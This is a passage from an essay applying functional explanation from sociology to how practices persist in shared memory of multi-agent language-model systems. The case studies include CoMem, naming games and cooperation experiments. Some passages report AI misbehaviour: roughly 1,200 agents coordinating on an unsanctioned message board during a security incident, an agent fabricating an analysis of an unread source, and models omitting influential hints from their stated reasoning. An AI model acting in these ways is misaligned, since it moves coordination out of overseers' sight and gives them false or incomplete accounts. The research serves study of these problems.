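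| Correct answers, delete by use | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Correct answers, delete by outcome | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model, delete by use | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Language model, delete by outcome | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

With correct answers, deletion by outcome gave the best result for all three agents. With a language model as judge, it was the worst rule for two of them, because the judge threw out records that were helping. Deletion by outcome does make an entry's survival depend on an effect, but the effect in question is a good score from the judge. Whether the entries that survive are also the useful ones depends on how accurate the judge is. (Keeping one entry at the expense of another raises further questions about competition, which a later section takes up.)

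### CoMem and its admission rule

*CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these rules in a shared store for teams of agents, designed to prevent "memory pollution". This term covers both the noise that builds up as agents fill the store with untested guesses and lucky successes, and the tendency of agents with different roles to become alike because they all read the same mixture of entries.

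CoMem gives each agent a private store and gives the team a collective pool. An entry passes through them as follows:

1. When a task ends, a language model condenses each agent's record of it into a few short lessons, which go into that agent's private store.
2. The software counts how many tasks in a row have passed without the agent retrieving a given lesson. Retrieval resets the count to zero. When the count exceeds a limit (five or six, depending on the benchmark), the software deletes the lesson.
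3. A lesson moves to the collective pool once its owner has used it in at least three tasks, provided that the average score on those tasks is no lower than the running average for all tasks.
4. Every agent can retrieve lessons from the pool. After each task, the software updates the score of each pool lesson that an agent retrieved, and it removes lessons whose scores stay too low.

Other agents begin checking a lesson only after it enters the pool, because until then only its owner can read it. Teammates contribute to the task score before that, but without having seen the lesson. Yu and colleagues describe admission to the pool as the result of "repeated, cross-agent verification", which their rule doesn't require.

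The admission rule also doesn't reliably separate useful lessons from lucky ones. The software retrieves lessons whose text resembles the current task, so if a lesson mentions a kind of task that the team finds easy, the agent will retrieve it mostly on easy tasks. The lesson's average score will then exceed the general average even if it contributes nothing, because the easiness of the task produces both the retrieval and the high score. Elster's example from Veyne involves a third factor of the same kind.

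Inside the pool, a lesson's utility U combines the team's result with ratings from the agents. Let R be the task score and q the average rating, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the default settings,

U = 0.5R + 0.5q
new score = 0.5 × (old score) + 0.5 × 100U.

A lesson is at risk of removal when its score falls below 30. Suppose a lesson has a score of 60, its tasks keep failing (R = 0), and the agents give it a middling rating (q = 0.5). Then 100U is 25, and three failures lower the score to 42.5, then 33.75, then about 29.4, which is below the threshold.

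Even in this carefully managed pool, some lessons could persist for reasons unrelated to any help they give. If every task that uses a lesson fails but agents keep rating it highly, its score approaches 50q. That is above 30 whenever q is greater than 0.6, so the lesson can stay in the pool. If every task succeeds, the score approaches at least 50, however badly the agents rate the lesson. The software updates only retrieved lessons, so one that nobody retrieves keeps its old score.

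Yu and colleagues tested CoMem in AlfWorld and on a set of planning puzzles called PDDL, using four existing frameworks for organising teams of agents. CoMem raised success by an average of 8.0 points in AlfWorld and 4.7 points on PDDL compared with the same teams without memory. It had the highest score in six of the eight combinations of framework and benchmark. Simpler shared memories often did worse than no memory. MemoryBank, which the researchers adapted from a single-agent method, lowered PDDL scores by 10 to 20 points. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to memory pollution, but they measured success and cost without checking whether the agents had become more alike.

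They also removed each part of CoMem in turn with two of the frameworks, AutoGen and DyLAN. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Memory | AutoGen, AlfWorld | AutoGen, PDDL | DyLAN, AlfWorld | DyLAN, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.10 | 69.52 | 80.60 | 67.78 |
| Private store only | 83.58 | 62.41 | 80.25 | 59.17 |
| Collective pool only | 85.07 | 65.10 | 77.61 | 67.22 |
| Both | 88.81 | 74.44 | 87.31 | 69.50 |

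On PDDL, each store alone did worse than no memory, but the two together did better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the private store protects slightly better against pollution. The figures don't support this very well, since the pool alone beat the private store alone in three of the four columns. The comparison also can't show what the admission rule contributes, because removing the private store also removed the rule, and every lesson went straight into the pool.

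The gains also depend on the settings. With AutoGen on PDDL, lowering the limit on unused private lessons from five to three reduced success from 74.44% to 66.21%, and raising the limit to eight reduced success to 67.33%, both below the score without memory. The main experiments use the limits that scored highest in this comparison, which may overstate the design's benefit. Yu and colleagues report no error bars, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

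### A naming convention without a shared store

In CoMem, software controls which entries survive. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents had no shared store, yet feedback still passed between agents across the group. The researchers repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24 copies of a model. Each chose a name from ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If they chose the same letter, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent's context contained both partners' choices and the points from its last five interactions. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points, but didn't mention a population or ask for general agreement.

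With each of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, all the agents in a population came to use the same letter. Three of the models got there by the fifteenth round, while the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat, was slower. In further tests with Llama-3-70B, populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

To see how this happened, the researchers examined Llama-3.1-70B with only two names, Q and M. Agents reused the same name after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. When two agents match on M, both are likely to use M again with their next partners, which makes further matches on M, and its continued use, more likely. Although each agent's record is private, this loop depends on the other agents, because no name would keep earning points for an agent whose partners all chose at random.

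The points may matter less than they seem to. With two names, "repeat after a match and switch after a mismatch" is the same behaviour as "use whatever the last partner used". An agent that follows this pattern can have eight different memories after two interactions. In Ashery and colleagues' list of what the model chose next, the last partner's name was the more likely choice for seven of the eight. An agent that ignored its points and copied its partner would behave much the same way. If agents do this, the convention might persist through imitation, with successful coordination as a by-product.

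The benefit is the same for every name, so it doesn't explain which name wins either. In its first interaction, Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, the share of M was 56.3%, because the model responded differently to mirror-image memories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.848. With the two names exchanged in its memory, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. Repeated play enlarged this difference. With Llama-3-70B, all 40 runs that offered Q and M ended in agreement on M. Something in the weights favoured M, but the effect appeared only once the agents had histories to respond to.

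Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name. The agreement usually held. But when Llama-3.1-70B agents all began with Q, the population switched to M on its own, even though every interaction in every agent's memory was a success with Q. In other tests, the researchers added agents that always used the rival name, to find how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name.

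### When memory keeps defection going

Ashery's agents gained by agreeing, but *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) studies agents whose interests conflict. The researchers placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a plane whose opposite edges join. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and where to move, and then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with every agent nearby. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors lose 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gains 2 and the cooperator loses 2. The researchers divided these amounts by one plus the distance between the players. They gave each agent random scores on five personality traits.

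The main variable was how many of its past interactions with each neighbour an agent's context included, from 0 to 3. These histories were private, as in the naming game. Agents with no history could still see what each neighbour was currently doing. The table shows the average share of agents that cooperated, over ten trials with personality scores and three without them.

| Interactions remembered per opponent | Cooperation, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities | Neighbours, with personalities |
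|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.962 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.834 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.750 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.0776 | 0.509 | 2.48 |

Without memory, cooperators gathered into large, stable clusters. With one remembered interaction, clusters formed and collapsed repeatedly. With three, the population soon scattered into isolated defectors. Leaving out the personality scores reduced the decline in cooperation but didn't eliminate it.

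Hishiki and colleagues compare the result to a punishment trap. One agent defects, its neighbour records the defection and defects in return, and the first agent then has a recorded reason to defect again. The trap can start without hostile agents, because half the population began as defectors and the software reversed each agent's choice with a probability of 3% at every step, which would affect about three agents in a population of 100. A longer history keeps these defections in the context for longer.

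If this account is right, defection helps sustain itself by feeding back through the group. It benefits nobody, since two defectors both lose points. Defection therefore meets Elster's requirement of a feedback loop but not his requirement of a benefit, so the loop doesn't show that defection serves a function for the population.

The evidence for what happens inside each agent is less firm. Hishiki and colleagues took the sentences about the past from the agents' stated reasons and used a separate program to score their tone from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with three remembered interactions. In the first 30 steps, it fell from +0.49 to −0.09. (The paper's text gives the last figure as +0.09 but calls it negative.) They infer that the model interprets memories more negatively as they get longer. But with so many defectors at the start, a longer history contains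 more defections to report, so the negative tone may be accurate. The results cover only one model, because the researchers removed a second, Gemma 3, from an earlier version of the paper until they can validate its results.

### Mailboxes on a message board

In both experiments, agents played a fixed game with a fixed form of memory. In a case from July 2026, agents changed how they used a shared store while they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of an unsanctioned message board where roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

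At first, agents posted most messages at the top level of the board, and the list became very long. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a directory as a personal mailbox. It announced the directory on the board and invited another agent to reply inside it, but no agent ever posted there.

About five hours later, agent 23619E ran into trouble because the top level had too many entries. It created an inbox and posted an instruction asking others to reply there. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agent came up with the idea independently. A few minutes later it tried to reply to agent 23619B, found that 23619B had no inbox, and went back to posting at the top level. Roughly five hours after that, 23619B sent a message to 23619E's inbox. By 11 July that inbox held 12 entries, and 23619B had created its own, which 23619E used.

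The convention then spread. About eight hours after 23619E created its inbox, another inbox appeared on the board. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it and copied the pattern, which is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. In their paraphrase, this agent reasoned that its own inbox might have a shorter list of entries than the whole board. Its inbox eventually collected 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes between 6 and 13 July.

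The unused mailbox shows the difference between storage and feedback. An agent had written the idea into a shared store and announced it, but agents didn't start using mailboxes. The long list was already a problem then, so need alone can't explain why the later attempt succeeded. Like a name in Ashery's experiment, a mailbox helps its owner only if other agents use it. The replies between 23619E and 23619B may have given the convention the start that the first mailbox lacked.

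It is less clear how much the benefit then kept the convention going. The agent that copied the pattern cited an advantage it expected, before it had received any mail. Its reasoning fits Cohen's purposive elaboration, in which someone adopts a practice because they foresee what it will do. The convention would show feedback only if agents kept using mailboxes because the shorter lists had helped them or because replies had arrived there. The 124 entries are compatible with that, but they could also have come from agents simply following the posted address.

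The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search the messages and transcripts for this history. They couldn't check much of the output by hand and expect that errors remain. They also warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well coordinated the agents were. An Alignment Forum post, *how good are slop vestigators*, tested AI models as investigators of an agent swarm and found that the top models covered at most 51% of the findings in the scoring rubric. The search behind this history could easily have missed an earlier copy of the mailbox pattern or a link between the first two mailboxes.

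Agents on the board also began to sign messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that a message comes from whoever holds a particular key. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. Wijk and colleagues add that a later set of agents rediscovered the board, signed from the start, and sent many more signed messages. The practice outlasted the agents that started it because the board was still there to read. The investigators didn't examine this later period, so it isn't known whether the newcomers adopted signing because it had worked or because they found it already in use.

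## When the agents recognise the benefit

One agent copied the mailbox pattern because it expected a shorter list of messages. One of the four agents sharing a notes file could likewise write, "Keep posting claims, it prevents overwrites." Two of Elster's five conditions for a functional explanation then seem to fail, because the agents who post claims intend the benefit and recognise that posting claims produces it. Their intention to prevent overwrites seems enough to explain why they post claims.

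Elster returned to this distinction in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007). Reinforcement can work without intention, but if people notice a reward and decide to seek it again, ordinary rational choice explains their behaviour. An infant who cries more often because its parents pick it up has probably not noticed the connection, but an older child who throws a tantrum to get its way has. Elster applied the same reasoning to employees whose managers pay them for reaching a target. The reward they expect explains their work, so there is "no need to appeal to actual reward".

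The difference between expected and actual reward matters for the notes file. If an agent posts claims only because of what it learned about file locks in training, the edits that survive later don't explain why it posts them. But the actual benefit is one of the causes of its next claim if the agent's expectation comes partly from the effects of earlier claims. Elster's feedback condition can therefore hold even when the conditions on intention and recognition fail.

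An agent's behaviour is intentional, in the sense used here, if some representation of the benefit in its context or weights makes the behaviour more likely. This leaves open whether the agent has a mind. Elster pointed out that intention can achieve some things that natural selection can't, such as accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. Writing the first claim in the notes takes time and protects nothing until another agent reads it. No earlier result could have favoured it, so it came from foresight, habit or chance. The practice might still persist because of its results.

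### Elster's table and Sundt's boats

Elster separated the source of new variants from the process that selects among them. Either can be intentional or not, which gives four combinations:

| | Unintended variation | Intended variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended selection** | Natural selection | Competition among firms |
| **Intended selection** | Gradual improvement of boats | Plant and animal breeding |

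The boat example comes from Eilert Sundt, a Norwegian minister and sociologist who learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862. Sundt observed that even a skilled builder never makes two boats exactly alike. The differences are accidental, but sailors notice when one boat handles better and recommend it as the model to copy. Over time the boats improve until any further small change would do more harm than good. Sundt added that builders could speed this up by making small changes on purpose, which would put the boats in the same cell as breeding.

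Firms combine the other two elements. Managers deliberately copy rivals or try new methods, but competition then determines which firms survive, and nobody has to intend that result.

A reflective note counts as breeding if an agent writes it to solve a problem and later keeps or deletes it depending on whether it helped. In some versions of Reflexion, the memory just drops its oldest critique. The agent still varies its notes on purpose, but nothing selects the better critiques.

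A note that software prunes by retrieval counts is closer to the firms. An agent wrote it for a reason, but the software deletes it if too few tasks retrieve it, without anyone judging its content. The developer who set the limit presumably hoped to keep useful notes. But the experiments on memory pools showed that a note can survive this rule just because its kind of task is common, so unintended selection doesn't have to favour what is beneficial.

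When a person approves a note, the selection is intended, and the note's cell depends on where it came from. If an agent proposed the note as an improvement, it belongs with breeding. If a summary accidentally dropped half of an old rule, and the person kept the shorter version because it worked better, the note belongs with Sundt's boats. The same accident followed by mechanical pruning would be closest to natural selection.

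The table shows that an agent's reason for writing a note can differ from the reason the note is still there. An agent might start posting claims to show the others how busy it is, and the claims might last because edits made without them keep disappearing. Elster's conditions are easiest to meet when no one intends the selection, even if the variation was deliberate.

Selection can also be more or less intentional. Elster quoted Darwin's distinction between breeders who set out to produce a new strain and an owner of pointers who breeds from his best dogs without expecting to change the breed. A person who approves a note because it helped with today's task may be like that owner, approving the note deliberately without intending the team-wide habit that grows from it.

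### Who decides which notes last

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the idea of selection directly to shared memory. They ask which of the notes that agents propose should become lasting shared records. They call the process that decides this a selection regime, and distinguish four:

| Regime | What decides | What it favours | Typical failure |
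|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned persistence | Nothing; notes stay without evaluation | Ease of storage | False notes persist |
| Constitutional or hybrid | Automated checks against principles that people wrote | Compliance with the principles | Gaps in the principles; reward hacking |
| Automatic | Tests or measurements | Measurable performance | Notes that raise the score without helping |
| Human-ratified | An operator or a governance process | Sound judgement and distinct roles for agents | Delay; operator bias |

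The researchers give reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI as examples of the hybrid regime. Both training methods change a model's weights, so they illustrate the general pattern rather than the management of notes. The researchers recommend automatic selection where a test can measure the desired quality and human approval where it can't, but they don't rank the regimes.

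The explanation for why a note lasts differs between these regimes. Under human ratification, a note lasts because someone judged it worth keeping, and its actual benefit matters only if it influenced that judgement. An automatic regime can make a note's survival depend directly on its results, provided the test measures them properly. The hybrid regime falls in between, since people choose the principles but don't examine each note. Under ungoverned persistence, as on an append-only board, notes remain regardless of their effect.

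Cuadros and colleagues illustrate the regimes with records from one running system. It held 12 records of events, ten of them ratified, and eight active principles, all ratified by the system's operator. A separate registry tracked 17 resources and 22 versions. They draw five traces from these records:

1. Before the governance rules existed, three plausible but false entries stayed in a memory file until an audit found them. The registry then marked the file as unselected.
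2. A lesson about procedure became a shared principle after ratification.
3. A reviewer found defects in a proposed version of the registry and marked it as failed. A revised version passed, and a later version updated the records.
4. A new agent gained access to the shared events and principles but kept its own role-specific memory separate.
5. After governance was in place, an agent fabricated an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator ratified a principle that agents should abstain rather than make something up.

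The third trace is the clearest evidence of selection because it includes a rejected candidate. If the records showed only accepted notes, an observer couldn't tell whether the review process ever rejected any.

The first trace shows why selection and influence need separate evidence. Cuadros and colleagues point out that memory can affect behaviour even if it wasn't selected. An entry may guide agents for weeks without anyone approving it.

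The fifth trace resembles a feedback loop but covers only part of one. A harmful event led to a principle meant to prevent similar events. The researchers don't claim that the principle persists because it works, which would require evidence that it reduced fabrication and that the reduction helped keep it in place. They describe the traces as observations from a single system, with no controlled comparison between regimes. They give no rate for false entries, because nobody audited all the earlier records, and they didn't measure whether the agents' roles stayed distinct. The traces show that a team can record how it selects memories, but not that human approval works better than the alternatives.

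### One agent's recognition and the group's

One reply to the difficulty about intention is that a single agent can recognise the benefit without the group recognising it. Suppose A understands why claims help and keeps this in its private notes, while B, C and D know only that claims appear in the shared file. If those three kept posting claims after A left, A's understanding would explain little of what the team does.

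An agent can also intend to benefit itself without intending to benefit the group. D might post a claim only to protect its own edit, while the team finishes more work. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* notes that the purposes in functional explanations generally belong to a society or group, not any individual's explicit purposes. The team's progress could therefore be unintended even though every claim has a purpose.

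This reply allows a functional explanation of what B, C and D do, but it concedes that intention explains A's behaviour. It also doesn't show that the benefit keeps the other three posting, since they may just be copying what they see. Similarly, if D would protect its own edits regardless of how the team fared, the team's progress is a by-product and doesn't explain what D does.

Recognition is also harder to confine to one agent than to one person. Once A writes its reason in the shared file, any agent that opens the file has that reason in its context. Even if A keeps it private, the other agents have the same weights, so they may well draw the same conclusion from similar records. The reply is most convincing when the agents see different parts of the evidence and none of them writes down an explanation.

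### Whether the stated reason does any work

A second reply is that an agent's stated reason may not be what produces its behaviour. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. He gave 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints. One type of hint suggested what the user believed, and another involved how a grader would score the answer. The study comprised 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, a classifier checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

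The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, from only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency to 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. In earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which Young followed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence but suppress it in the answer. An agent writes entries in a shared notes file for others to read, so they are more like final answers than private reasoning and may omit causes that appear in the agent's reasoning. The percentages are imprecise, since the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points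 when Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases.

These results show that models leave out real causes, but the reason they give might still be another real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a way to check. If negating a statement in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the statement was irrelevant to it. For the notes file, an experimenter could change "it prevents overwrites" to "it does not prevent overwrites" and see whether the agents post fewer claims.

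A model's stated reasoning sometimes affects what it does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as well as work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Posting a claim is easy, so an agent's explanation for it is less likely to have affected its action than, say, the steps it writes while tracing a difficult bug.

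A written reason might still influence the agents that read it, even if it didn't influence the one that wrote it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents with fixed weights use two kinds of stored experience, full records of past attempts and short lessons drawn from those records. They altered each kind and measured how well the agents did. For the lessons, they scrambled key parts, substituted irrelevant text, or replaced everything with meaningless symbols.

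When the context held both full records and lessons, damaging the records generally hurt performance, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. In tests of ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, on web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of tasks. Replacing their content with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes slightly improved the results, so having some text in that position apparently helped, whatever it meant. Full records also mattered more than lessons in household tasks with G-Memory, a framework in which several agents share their experience.

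Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to vague lessons, partly to the models' tendency to favour the immediate situation over retrieved text, and partly to tasks the models could already do from training. An entry about claims is less vague because it names a specific action. Still, the findings suggest that later agents may respond more to examples of claims followed by successful edits than to the sentence explaining why claims help.

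Under this second reply, the condition on intention can still hold, because a stated purpose doesn't prove that the purpose drives the practice. But the condition on recognition fails, because an agent that correctly records that claims prevent overwrites has recognised the benefit, even if it would have posted claims anyway. The reply also doesn't support a functional explanation. If the stated reason has no effect on the practice, the real cause could be a habit from training or the sight of earlier claims, and neither depends on the benefit.

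### Merton's manifest functions

The conditions on intention and recognition may be too strict. Merton also counted intended benefits as functions, and called them manifest. He introduced the distinction because sociologists kept confusing people's motives with the consequences of what they did, and he observed that the two "vary independently". By his definition, preventing lost edits is still a function of claims when the agents recognise it, but it becomes manifest instead of latent.

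Merton thought latent functions deserved more attention, because sociologists studying a manifest function mostly check whether a plan achieved its aim. If a company introduces a wage plan to reduce staff turnover, a sociologist can check whether turnover fell. One who is also interested in latent functions will ask how the plan affected the workers' trade union. Claims could also have latent functions. They leave a record of who worked on which file, which might help an agent trace the source of a bug hours later. The agents might recognise that claims prevent overwrites and never notice this second benefit.

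Without the two conditions, a functional explanation could include the agents' recognition of the benefit as one of its steps. Claims prevent losses, an agent notices and records this, and agents post more claims as a result. The actual benefit helps sustain the practice, and Cohen could accept this as a purposive elaboration.

When agents recognise the benefit, functional explanation becomes harder to distinguish from explanation by purpose. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, considered standard examples such as religious rituals and peacemaking ceremonies. He remarked that nobody supposes intentional design links their benefits to their existence, so the difficulty was to find another link. In the notes file, the link may just be that an agent saw claims working and decided to continue, which Elster would call an intentional explanation.

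Merton's definition also supports this reply less than it first appears to. It allows an intended benefit to be a function, but as Cohen objected, a practice can have a function without existing because of it. The important question is whether past benefits affect what the agents do next. If they do, an experimenter should expect much the same behaviour whether the explanation is called functional or intentional. If the agents act only on an expectation from training, the actual benefit doesn't explain the practice, even if that expectation is correct.

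### The same practice with and without a stated reason

Suppose first, as before, that A recommends claims in the notes after losing an edit, and B later reports that they work. This time A also explains that claims prevent overwrites. If this reason actually influences the agents, the variation and the selection are both intentional. The best explanation for why the agents post claims is that they expect the claims to protect their edits.

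Whether feedback also sustains the practice depends on how that expectation responds to results. Suppose C starts to ignore claims and edits are overwritten again. If the other agents notice and revise A's advice, their expectation depends on what claims actually achieve. The explanation is still intentional, but it includes a feedback loop. If they keep repeating that claims prevent overwrites while their edits are being lost, the benefit they expect may still explain the practice, but the actual benefit can't.

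Now suppose that no agent writes anything about overwrites. The software saves a record of the steps in each piece of work and gives later agents similar records as examples. Some records happen to begin with a claim. From time to time, the software deletes records that served as examples for edits that other agents then overwrote. Initially 25 records include a claim and 100 don't. At each round of pruning, the software deletes one in five of the records with claims and three in five of the others:

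| | Records with a claim | Records without | Share with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| After one round | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| After two rounds | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The agents see more and more examples with claims. If they tend to copy what they retrieve, they will post more claims, and their new records will further increase the share of examples with claims. The practice spreads because it protects edits. The causal path passes through the group, since a claim protects an edit only if another agent reads it and works elsewhere. If the agents neither intend nor recognise this benefit, the case meets all five of Elster's conditions.

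The developer intended to keep examples of successful work but never considered claims, much like Darwin's owner of pointers. Because the developer isn't one of the four agents, this intention doesn't conflict with Elster's conditions on the actors and the group. The lack of any written link between claims and overwrites is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents may make the connection without writing it down.

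The result depends on the deletion rule. If the software counted only retrievals, and tasks retrieved both kinds of record equally often, the share of records with claims would stay near 20%. The pruning would still be silent, but it wouldn't support a functional explanation.

After the second round, an agent might notice that many of the surviving records begin with a claim and add a note explaining why claims help. The pruning would still explain how claims had become common by then. After that, both the pruning and the agents' deliberate use of claims could sustain the practice.

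## Fast loops, short runs and the slower loop of training

The pruning explains why claims became common, but it can't explain why an agent posted the first one, because any edit the first claim saved came later. This is why, as Elster argued, consequences can explain only behaviour that recurs.

This makes the number of turns more important than the length of the run. Suppose the four agents post forty claims in the first ten minutes, before any of them has saved a file. No outcome has reached the notes yet, so the loop hasn't completed a turn. Now suppose an agent posts one claim each morning for a week, after checking whether the previous day's edit survived. It posts only seven claims, but the loop can complete six turns. On the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied, where an agent waited hours for the first reply in its new inbox, one turn may have taken most of a working day.

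One turn is enough for the effect of one claim to help cause the next. But one turn is weak evidence that the effect sustains the practice, because a practice may continue for a while after what sustained it is gone.

### Reinforcement and selection

Elster describes two ways consequences can feed back. Reinforcement makes an individual more likely to repeat behaviour that had a rewarding result. Selection changes the makeup of a population without changing any individual in it. In his example, 10 of 100 animals forage efficiently and leave 10 surviving offspring each, while the other 90 leave 5 each. If the offspring forage as their parents did, efficient foragers make up 100 of the next 550 animals, or about 18%. At the same rates, their share passes 30% in the following generation and 60% two generations after that, although no animal has changed how it forages.

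In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the American psychologist Skinner distinguished three kinds of selection. Natural selection acts on species. Operant conditioning, his term for reinforcement, acts on the behaviour of an individual animal or person, making actions with rewarding results more frequent. The evolution of cultures acts on the practices of groups. Only operant conditioning is fast enough to observe from moment to moment. Skinner called it "selection in progress" and compared it to a hundred million years of natural selection squeezed into a very short time.

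The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs kept the two apart. He built his book *Evolutionary Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1981) around reinforcement, and defended the idea a year later in a reply to Elster. In the Spanish version of that reply, Van Parijs (1986), in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, set out three differences:

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
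| What changes | The make-up of a population | The habits of a single entity |
| What decides | Chances of reproduction | Chances of satisfaction, by the entity's own standard |
| Does the link between behaviour and effect have to register? | No | Yes, though perhaps dimly and only now and then |

The last row matters most for a notes file. An efficient forager leaves more offspring whether or not any animal notices why. A claim that saves an edit changes nothing by reinforcement unless some trace of the result reaches an agent. (A memory that keeps some entries and discards others can work more like natural selection, which the next section takes up.)

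Skinner argued that past rewards change people, rather than giving them stored information to look up later. An agent with fixed weights, however, does look up a record of past rewards. Skinner allowed that "storage" might be a fair word for cultures, which keep part of what they have learned in documents and artifacts. A team of agents with a notes file stores its results in the same way, but it can act on them within minutes.

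Elster notes that in experiments where rewards stop, animals give up pressing a lever sooner if every press used to be rewarded than if rewards came after a randomly varying number of presses. Claims resemble the irregular schedule, because most edits would have survived anyway and only an occasional claim prevents a loss. Agents might therefore go on posting claims long after claims have stopped helping. This is a conjecture, but an agent that reads that claims save an edit now and then has little reason to stop after a day without a saved edit.

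Reinforcement doesn't reliably lead to the best behaviour either. Elster describes an animal with two levers. One gives a reward after a random number of presses, so more presses bring more rewards. The other rewards the first press after a random period of time, so presses before then are wasted. The animal would get the most rewards by working the first lever and trying the second occasionally. In experiments, animals press the second far more than that, until the average reward per press is the same for both. So even if reinforcement keeps a team posting claims, there may be a better practice that the team seldom uses.

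### From one life to a group

Van Parijs argued that reinforcement gives functional explanation the mechanism it needs in social science, much as natural selection does in biology. He agreed with Elster that anyone offering such an explanation must supply a mechanism, but disagreed about whether one was available. In *Reply to comments*, Elster (1983) described Van Parijs's view as fairly close to his own, and said they disagreed about the nature and importance of mechanisms that work without intention. He still thought that successful functional explanations are rare outside biology. A reviewer of Elster's 2007 book replied that they are common and powerful, and that some such process must underlie efficient markets.

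Language is the clearest case for Van Parijs. Each speaker tries out expressions and keeps the ones that work better. A community's habits are the sum of many such individual histories of trial and error, which he calls collective reinforcement. Somebody has to notice the benefit at some point, if only vaguely, but most speakers are unaware of it most of the time. On this view, the recognition that reinforcement requires is compatible with what Merton called a latent function.

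Claims on files could spread in the same way. Any agent can post a claim, see how its edit turns out, and post another, so four agents might repeat this loop dozens of times in an afternoon.

Other practices can't be tried by one member at a time. Van Parijs's example is an economic system, whose effects on productivity appear only when a whole society adopts it. For a team of agents, an equivalent would be a rule that everyone stops editing while one agent combines their work. If only two of the four agents obey, nobody learns how well the rule performs. Van Parijs saw a dilemma here. A society that rarely changes such arrangements has too few trials to find out which is best, but if it changes them often, no arrangement persists for a functional explanation to explain.

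His solution was to let the rate of change depend on how badly things are going. A team that tries a new arrangement whenever it loses more than five edits in an hour, and otherwise leaves things alone, will drift away from bad arrangements and stay with the first tolerable one. Mathematicians call this an absorbing Markov process, in which the system moves at random among states until it reaches one that it is very unlikely to leave. A handful of trials may be enough. But this explanation is weaker, as Van Parijs acknowledged. The team's arrangement persists because it isn't bad enough to abandon, and the team may never have tried a much better one.

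He also warned that reaching a stable state isn't enough. A stone with one broad, flat side will end up resting on that side because waves easily dislodge it from any other position, but it would be silly to say that it lies there for the sake of stability. Similarly, a notes file may settle into a format and keep it because no agent ever changes it, rather than because the format brings any benefit.

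Late effects cause a further difficulty, because people are unlikely to connect them with their causes. Agents have some advantage over people, since a written record of a claim doesn't fade. But an agent still has to link the claim to its result, and a result that appears only after the run has ended can't help sustain the practice during that run.

Van Parijs thought conflicting interests were the most serious threat. Reinforcement of a whole society depends on its members judging a practice by roughly the same standard. Agents that share one set of tests may do so. But if each agent is scored on its own files, a claim on an entire directory could help the agent that posts it and hold up the other three. That agent would then record a success and the others a failure, and which account prevailed would depend on who wrote more or whose entries the others happened to read. Van Parijs concluded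 that functional explanation in Marxism was legitimate in principle, but under conditions so strict that Marxists would do better to work on approaches such as game theory.

Skinner held that a culture evolves because of a practice's effect on the group, not because of the rewards to individual members. In his view, people follow a practice because groups that induced their members to follow it survived and passed it on. This kind of selection requires many groups, some of which fail, so it can't happen within a run that has only one team. In such a run, the group's benefit can sustain a practice only if it reaches the agents as a result that they or their software respond to.

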